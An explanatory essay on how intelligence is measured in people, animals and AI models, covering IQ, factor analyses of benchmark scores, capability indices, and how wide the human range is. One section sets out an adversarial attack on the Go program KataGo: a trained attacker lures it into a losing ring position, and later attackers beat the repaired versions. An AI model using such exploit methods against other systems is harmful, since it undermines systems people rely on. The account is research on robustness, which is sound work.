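Claims that somebody has an IQ well above 200 usually come from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied the result by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical eleven-year-old got 220. The method makes no sense for adults, because a twenty-year-old who reasons like a typical forty-year-old isn't twice as intelligent as a typical twenty-year-old.

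Bostrom discusses an AI with an IQ of 6,455 in *Superintelligence*. On the modern scale, this would be the top score in a population whose size is a number with about 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No such population exists, so the score has no meaning.

Bostrom himself chose the number 6,455 to show that IQ is useless for this purpose, although for a different reason. IQ is informative about people because we know, for example, that high scorers tend to do better at school and in difficult jobs than people who score below average. We don't know what an IQ of 6,455 would imply about an AI, and Bostrom writes that such an AI might lack even the general intelligence of a normal adult. It could be "a bundle of special-purpose algorithms" that answers IQ questions superbly and does little else.

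He therefore sets IQ aside and lists six tasks that would give a machine power: improving intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. He then considers what a machine that excelled at each task could do. This profile of abilities describes a superintelligence much better than a single score would.

Even a perfect IQ test could not measure how far a machine surpasses people. A machine that did slightly better than everyone and one that did a thousand times more work without a mistake would both rank first, so both would score about 195.

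### General factors in animals

To look for g in mice, researchers give a group of mice several tasks and check whether the same mice do well on all of them. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments with five learning tasks, in which one factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the differences between mice, much as in people. *A Modular Mind* gives a wider range for mice, from 23 to 44 per cent. Most bird species tested have given similar results. Song sparrows were an exception, with two factors instead of one, perhaps because their performance on some tasks was unreliable.

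These percentages are similar to the human ones but may have a different cause. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose. If every task involves learning to associate a signal with food, animals that are good at this will do well on all of them, whether or not they have any broader ability. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that people may be more likely to solve such tasks by working out a rule. Burkart and colleagues find the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but want researchers to show, especially in primates, that the factor reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Flaim (2020) calls the results from animal test batteries inconsistent, with some similarities to human results.

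For *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026), Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. The differences between the apes were stable, so the tasks were measuring something real about each animal. But The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* reports that only some of the abilities were correlated, mainly on nonsocial tasks, and that the results are evidence against a single general factor. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn suggests looking for ways to divide up cognition "other than the ones that we put in place for humans". With 48 animals, a correlation of 0.2 is hard to tell from zero, so the study can't rule out a weak general factor.

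### From mouse to human

A mouse's score compares it with other mice, just as a person's IQ compares them with other people, so finding g in mice would not put mice and people on the same scale. To compare species, researchers have to give them the same tasks.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Half the battery was about the physical world, with tasks such as following a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity, and on these the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding what somebody was pointing at, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about half as often. The children may have had an unfair advantage because the testers were human. Even so, the gap between a child and a chimpanzee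 depends on the task.

In another study from 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa seemed to find a task at which a chimpanzee beats people. Numerals appeared briefly on a screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, and university students about 40 per cent. But Ayumu, unlike the students, had practised for years, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched his accuracy after practising. This makes it doubtful that chimpanzees have superior short-term memory, the example Russell used against Kelly.

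Russell's argument still works with other examples, such as Kelly's acorn-burying squirrels. Burkart and colleagues note that evolution can improve an animal's memory for stored food without making it any better at other things. They also describe digging wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. A wasp interrupted partway through has to start the whole routine again. The routine looks intelligent when nothing interrupts it, so a test that recorded only the finished nest would not reveal how inflexible it is.

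A rough ranking of species is still defensible, since an adult human can learn to do far more kinds of things than a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can presumably learn more than a mouse. But these experiments provide no common unit for measuring the distances between species, so they don't support Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might be smart compared with humans in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

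The human lead also comes partly from what people learn from one another. Burkart and colleagues favour the view that animals, including people, build many of their skills through social learning as they grow up, and the children in Herrmann's study were ahead at exactly the tasks that make such learning possible. An adult who can do algebra is using methods that other people took centuries to develop. When people rank single minds on a chart from mouse to human, they credit all of this to the individual human brain.

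## Are AI systems better or worse across the board?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the correlations between their scores are stronger than those psychologists find in people. But these correlations only describe how the models compare with one another. The same models can be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

### The first factor studies

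To look for a counterpart of g in machines, researchers need scores from many AI systems on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. By 2023 there were enough large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to try this.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fit the scores better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the three as comprehension, reasoning and plain language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between models, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

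In the same study, models that had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). It would be odd for the same training to improve one skill and damage the other if both depended on one general ability. But the sample was small, and nine of the 29 models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

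*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the factor accounted for 66 per cent of the differences in scores.

The choice of tests explains some of this. All 12 consisted of text, none measured spatial ability, and nine came from the same collection of exam-style questions. Three tests of factual knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, much as designers of human tests do. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, one meant to measure reasoning and the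 other learned skill.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability". They avoid the word "intelligence" because the models may mostly be showing what they have learned, just as someone can pass an exam by studying past papers.

### One number for each model

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every test, but AI models rarely do. Developers stop using a benchmark once models get nearly everything right, often within a year or two. A model from 2020 and a model from 2026 may therefore have no useful benchmark in common.

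Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round this. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the others at Google DeepMind. Their method gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, both on the same scale:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's ability.
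- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them expected scores of 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. A harder benchmark would separate them much more clearly. On one with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4, GPT-5 should score 50 per cent and GPT-4 only 1.5 per cent.

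A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared as long as other models' scores link their tests.

Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Globaia's chart of the index shows the best model's score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

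Epoch AI says that equal differences in the index should in theory be equally impressive, which would make the progress from 150 to 174 slightly larger than the progress from 130 to 150. But the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps depends on the statistical model, as it does with IQ.

The index gives a reasonable order of models, but treating its points as equal in size is only a convention. Suppose we replace every ability C in the formula with e^C, do the same for every difficulty, and adjust the curve to match. On the original scale, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are at 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so the two gaps are roughly equal. On the new scale they are at 4.95, 8.08 and 14.15, and the second gap is nearly twice the first. Every predicted score stays the same, so benchmark scores can't show which scale is correct.

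### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, summarises a model's ability with a different single number, its "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

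Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons. A straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.85). Each doubling of the time horizon went with an increase of about 0.19 in ability. Predictions from individual benchmarks were usually less accurate, with a median R² of 0.62.

Hours are easier to understand than index points, but the time horizon is still an index. Someone has to choose the tasks, and the index works only if the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for AI. Long multiplication, for example, would not fit. The close agreement between the two measures is also less impressive than it looks, because both have risen steadily for years, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated.

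### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues say that AI ability is not really a single number. They used one because it was the simplest thing to try, and it predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The prediction errors have a pattern, however. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

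Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same pattern using principal components. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second separates models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were small enough to be noise, and the second was borderline.

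This analysis may slightly exaggerate how alike the benchmarks are, because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models. This tends to hide what is unusual about each model.

Claude's profile has changed since then. Epoch AI now also calculates indices for particular fields, which keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate a model's ability from, say, its mathematics scores alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models were still better at software than their general scores would predict. In mathematics, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, closer than earlier models had been.

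### Why do the scores rise together?

Epoch AI sets out two possible explanations for the large first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want models that can do many things.

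Part of the common factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. If you tested the vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed of people aged from three to thirty, the scores would be strongly correlated because the toddlers would come last in everything, even though running doesn't depend on vocabulary. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, but it warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. The models with METR time horizons, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

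Size has a similar effect. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the scores that size alone would predict, the average correlation between the remainders was 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the pattern, but much of it remains. The rest need not reflect a single ability, since models of the same size also differ in the amount and quality of their training data.

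Kearns goes further and argues that the largest factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of what the tasks had in common. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and scales the scores with an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the figures were 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, while including size made little difference. Whether language models appear to have one main ability or two depends partly on how the researcher scales the scores.

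Shared training data could also produce correlations across subjects without any general ability. Language models are trained on much the same books, websites and computer code. A model trained on more of this material will have learned more law, medicine and history, even if learning law does not improve its performance in medicine.

Developers' choices also matter. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and they spend heavily on training material for particular industries. Epoch AI takes this spending as some evidence for the contingent world, since a developer who could improve everything at once would have less need to pay for each field separately. It also thinks the Claude pattern points slightly that way, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Neither argument is strong, because training in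 one industry might still help in others.

A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data. If the systems that usually lead also led on that benchmark, the result would support the deep explanation. This is difficult to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

The common factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. The studies have found it in general-purpose language models. The ECI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, and neither Stockfish nor AlphaFold appears, because Stockfish can't answer a law question and AlphaFold can't write a program. If researchers included hundreds of systems like these, with zeros for everything outside their specialities, the correlations would be much weaker.

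### What the benchmarks leave out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are often unrealistic, lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only part of the work that people pay for. This is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs tasks that researchers can give to many models under the same conditions and mark consistently. Algebra problems fit those requirements much better than a task like keeping a team together through a bad year.

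Even small changes in what counts as success can alter how models rank. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on two ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use abstract puzzles, with results from LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Users did not always prefer the models that did better on the puzzles. The ECI excludes contests like LMArena because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

The method's result also depends on how tasks are counted. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would roughly double its influence.

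### Better than other models, worse than people

A common factor among AI models is compatible with a very uneven profile relative to people. The difficulties in the ECI are difficulties *for AI models*, and people may find the same tasks hard or easy for quite different reasons. In this invented example both tests have a slope of 1:

| | Difficulty for AI | Typical human score | Model with ability 2 | Model with ability 4 |
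|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Test B | 3 | 90% | 27% | 73% |

A single number, its ability, describes each model perfectly, and the stronger model beats the weaker one on both tests. Yet both models score well above people on test A and below people on test B. Models overtake people on test A once their ability passes 1, but on test B only once it passes 5.2. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, models would overtake people on test B almost eight years after doing so on test A.

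*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, another forum post, tries to place groups of people on the scale by treating them as if they were models. It warns that a single scale fits only approximately, and that including people makes the fit worse for this reason.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much current scores vary. The first four rows of the table are OpenAI's own figures, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The two results for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, come from Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

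| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit weaknesses in software | 100% | None reported |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% at the first attempt, 99.2% within four | None reported |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with many steps | 59.3% | None reported |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 | Programming tasks | 57.7% | None reported |
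| ARC-AGI-3, with special software | Solve unfamiliar puzzles | 99.9% | Fewer actions than people on 96% of levels |
| ARC-AGI-3, neutral set-up | Solve unfamiliar puzzles | 62.7% | None reported |

Without human scores, the first four rows show only that some tests are harder for the model than others. A 59 per cent score on professional work could be lower than an average employee's or higher than any human's. The perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't prove that the model is superhuman, because a top security expert might also get everything right.

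ARC-AGI-3 does include a human comparison, in which the model needed on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the people who solved the same puzzles. But the model used a special layer of software that rival developers could not use. With that software it scored 98.6 per cent, according to Engadget. Its score fell by more than a third in the neutral set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses for all models. The foundation pointed out that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI, since the puzzles are much more limited than the real world.

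The scores with and without tools are both valid. People also do better with a notebook than without one, and a company that uses the model will give it whatever software helps. But an ability profile describes a model together with its tools, so anyone who says that "the model" has surpassed people should say which tools it had.

Whether a model looks mediocre or excellent can also depend on how a test counts success. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial analysis, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If its chance of success were the same for every question, it would be right about 91 per cent of the time on any one attempt. Which figure is more useful depends on whether anyone will check the model's work.

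Developers' comparisons with their rivals need similar care. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI's model was scored on all 122 tasks and Claude on only 113.

The contrast between fields is clearer in research. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In July 2026, however, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI systems struggled to improve at a complicated board game by playing it, although many people who could never follow the proof get better at a board game after a few evenings.

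### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

A system's ability can also be uneven within a single field, such as the game of Go. By 2022 KataGo, a freely available Go program, was stronger than any human champion. Researchers then trained a second program solely to beat it. The new program won nearly all its games against KataGo, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat easily.

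Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. In 2023 a strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to win almost every game in a series against KataGo, without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against some other leading programs.

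The result is hard to fit into any simple ranking. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick. This is the same kind of circle as in the example with three machines and three tasks, but here it occurs within one game with clear rules.

To fix this weakness, researchers trained KataGo on positions like those that had fooled it, put it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. These repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but new attackers trained against the repaired programs still won most of their games, usually with a variation on the same idea.

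KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it plays better than any champion in ordinary games, but not in the sense that no person can beat it. Human champions have weaknesses too, but one who lost to the same trick twice would work out what was happening. KataGo doesn't learn from its defeats unless somebody retrains it. This difference matters most where an opponent can search for a weakness in advance, as in computer security or war. It would matter less in drug design, where no opponent is looking for the system's weaknesses.

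### Will the unevenness fade?

On one view, the present gaps are temporary. The best models keep improving on nearly every benchmark, and developers have the money and methods to work on whatever still lags. Claude's weakness in mathematics seems to have shrunk within a few generations. In the invented example above, a model that keeps improving eventually passes people on test B as well. It is then better than people across the board, even if its profile is still uneven.

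On the other view, AI systems will become superhuman one field at a time, and some fields will take very long. Epoch AI thinks developers may be able to keep raising every benchmark, provided they can get suitable training data and enough computing power. But if the world is more contingent than deep, developers will have to keep paying for each improvement. Genewein and colleagues also think many cognitive tasks may still require people and become economic bottlenecks, although this would increase the pressure to automate them.

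The two views differ less about whether AI systems will match people at everything than about how long it will take. No result here shows that any human ability is permanently out of reach for machines, and several gaps have closed quickly. But how fast models improve on benchmarks is a poor guide to how fast the remaining gaps will close, because developers choose benchmarks that are easy to mark and then train for them. They have much less to train on when the results of work are slow or disputed. The Go programs also suggest that a weakness can survive direct attempts to remove it, even in a game where every result is clear.

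The evidence so far suggests that AI will surpass human experts field by field. If this pattern continues, machines may for a long time be far better than every expert in software security or mathematics and still not meet the usual definitions of superintelligence, because those definitions also require them to surpass experts in the fields where AI progress is slowest.

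## How far apart are ordinary and brilliant people?

How long AI takes to get from ordinary human ability to that of the best experts depends partly on how far apart the two are. Yudkowsky has argued that they are very close, and that AI should therefore pass from one to the other quickly. In practice, machines took decades to get from beginner to champion at board games, but only a few years to cover a similar range in competition mathematics.

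### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky describes a picture he used to draw in lectures. He says intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top because we deal only with other people. He draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to the right.

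He places the two men almost together because their brains have the same design, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He suggests that Einstein had at most some "minor genetic differences", like adjustments to an engine, and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the argument with more measures, including the number of neurons and the amount of evolution needed. Alexander says the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial on any of these measures compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

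When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

Bostrom included a similar diagram in *Superintelligence* and predicted from it that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human. People who judge AI by human standards would then see little to impress them for years before AI suddenly surpassed everyone.

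The forecast doesn't follow from the similarity of human brains. Chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so sharing those parts doesn't make two minds close in ability. A chimpanzee's inability to tell an ordinary person from a brilliant one is also weak evidence that the two are close, since someone who reads no Chinese can't tell a Chinese nursery rhyme from a Chinese physics paper, even though the texts are very different.

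*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, objects more generally that things with similar designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, but the best runners are far faster than the worst. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy person's, yet an engineer who had built the first would not be close to building the second.

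Genetics may explain how such similar brains come to differ so much. Each generation has new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of these mutations affect thinking, people will differ in intelligence even if the best human brain is very hard to improve on, just as random changes to a machine are more likely to damage it than improve it. If Einstein was brilliant mainly because he had fewer harmful mutations than other people, an engineer could learn very little from his example about how to build something cleverer than him.

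### Games and photographs

A more direct test is to look at how long machines have taken to cross the human range at particular tasks. AI Impacts (2020) compiled several histories:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than any human, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | Over 30 |
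| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, about 2012 | Trained person, about 2015 | 3 |

The dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are based on results against other rated players. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the first complete chess program seems to have reached that level in 1957, according to an unsourced diagram in a 1999 book. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range.

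The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

Part of that time was spent getting from beginner to trained player, which has little to do with brilliance. But programs were also slow to cross the upper part of the range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks programs on ordinary computers from 1984, when they were rated 1631, slightly above the average player's 1500, to 2005, when they passed the best humans.

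*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took between 30 and 49 years to get from beginner level to beating the best human player. The first program dates from 1968, informed guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and the range ends in 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match, and in October a new version won 89 out of 100 games against the May version. Grace argues that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in just over 11 per cent of games, the October version would beat him in more than half. This assumes that a player who does well against one opponent will do correspondingly well against another. The amateurs who beat KataGo show that this assumption can fail, but 2017 is still a reasonable date.

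According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), machines took about four years to get from the first draughts program to beginner level, and then about 38 to surpass all human players. Yudkowsky's picture suggests the opposite, with slow progress to the bottom of the human range and then fast progress through it. AI Impacts cautions that most of its well-documented cases are board games, and that general intelligence may behave differently because practice may matter less.

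Image recognition results fit his view better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. The test allows five guesses at the category of the object in a photograph. Many categories are dog breeds, so an untrained person mostly lacks the names. The usual figure for a trained person comes from one AI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on several hundred images and then got about 5 per cent wrong. The three-year gap is therefore between someone who hadn't practised the task and someone who had.

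AI may not have overtaken people at image recognition even by 2015. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, describes a later study that accepted more than one correct label and separated living things from objects, which removed much of the difficulty of choosing the right name. The median person then scored 99 per cent and the best model 95.

### From competition problems to the Olympiad

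Mathematics is a better test of Yudkowsky's claim, because both an ordinary educated person and a brilliant one have been scored on the same problems. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of school competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got about 90 per cent. The best language model they tested got about 7 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported about 95 per cent for its o1 model on a sample of the problems.

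Machines went from roughly the student's level to the medallist's in just over two years. The companies measured these scores themselves, and the problems had been public since 2021, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

The Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students, largely avoids this problem because it sets six new questions each year. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Two prominent mathematicians marked the answers by the Olympiad's rules. But people had translated the questions into a formal language for the systems, which took up to three days on a question, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

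At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the time limit and scored 35, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, based on marking by three former medallists it had recruited. Neither model solved the sixth question, though a few contestants did.

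By 2026 AI systems were attempting research problems. Genewein and colleagues give one example, a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so readers don't have to trust a company's graders. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

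Yudkowsky predicted the pace of AI progress better than some of his critics. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. But in 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, and confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to cross it. He added that this distance was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024.

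Some of his readers replied that he had nothing to concede, because the diagram was mainly about the space to the right of Einstein. Evidence about the human range can't settle that separate claim.

### Why time is a poor measure of distance

A crossing time depends on both the size of the gap and how fast the machines were improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these increase "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, about tenfold a year.

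Suppose that getting from ordinary to brilliant at some task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. That increase would take about 23 years with cheaper hardware alone, but four years at the combined rate. The people and the task are the same in both cases, so the shorter time doesn't show that the human range is narrow.

Machines' slow progress from ordinary to champion play in board games doesn't prove that the gap between ordinary and brilliant people is wide, either. Early chess programmers had small budgets and very slow computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish from roughly the last decade and attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in computer chess to faster hardware. If someone had spent as much on chess in 1960 as companies now spend on language models, machines might have crossed the gap sooner. Their slow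 progress is evidence against Bostrom's forecast, which was about time, but it is weaker evidence about how much people's minds differ.

The training method also affects where progress slows. Language models learn from text written mostly by people who are not geniuses, so imitation can quickly bring a model to an ordinary standard. Developers then need other methods, such as rewarding the model for solving hard problems, to take it further. If progress from ordinary to brilliant is slow, the reason might therefore be a shortage of brilliant examples. This explanation is plausible, but it would lead us to expect a slowdown at the human average, and models' scores on many tests have kept rising steadily.

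### Wide on one measure, narrow on another

"How wide is the human range?" has no answer until somebody chooses a measure. In chess, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is 1,382 points above an average player's 1500 and 676 points below the 3558 of the best program of 2020. At those ratings, the average player would score about one point in 2,850 games against Carlsen, and Carlsen would score about one point in 50 games against the program. The gap between the two people is about twice the gap between Carlsen and the program, whereas Yudkowsky's line puts ordinary and brilliant people close together and superintelligence far beyond them. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

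Now suppose the average player, Carlsen and the program each play an opponent who picks legal moves at random. All three would win practically every game, so on that measure there is no difference between them.

Even the best human performance can improve. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record is higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analyse 2.8 million decisions by elite players and also argue that AI has improved human play.

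Scientists look very unequal if we count what they produce. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. He suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, knowing when to stop and responding well to criticism, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better at each would then produce about 26 times as much (1.5^8), so a modest difference in abilities can lead to an enormous difference in output.

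AI Impacts also cites the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian university students. In one year, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, so the difference can't be expressed as a ratio. It also notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres but four times as fast over a mile. AI Impacts concludes that the range of human ability is substantial compared with the range below it, but acknowledges that training, character or a mixture of unrelated skills might explain much of the difference in performance.

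A gap in ability can also look larger when measured by errors instead of successes. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* records that the best program in the 2012 photograph competition mislabelled 16.4 per cent of images, when every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25 per cent. Compared with a program that mislabelled 25 per cent, it got about a ninth more images right and made about a third fewer errors. Similarly, a doctor who is right 99 per cent of the time seems hardly better than one who is right 98 per cent of the time, but makes half as many mistakes.

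### The human gap as a unit

Some forecasters use the gap between ordinary and excellent people as a unit for measuring superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an ASI in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) by its lead over the best humans. On nearly every kind of mental work, that lead must be "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". A formula for a related milestone shows that "2x greater" means twice as large.

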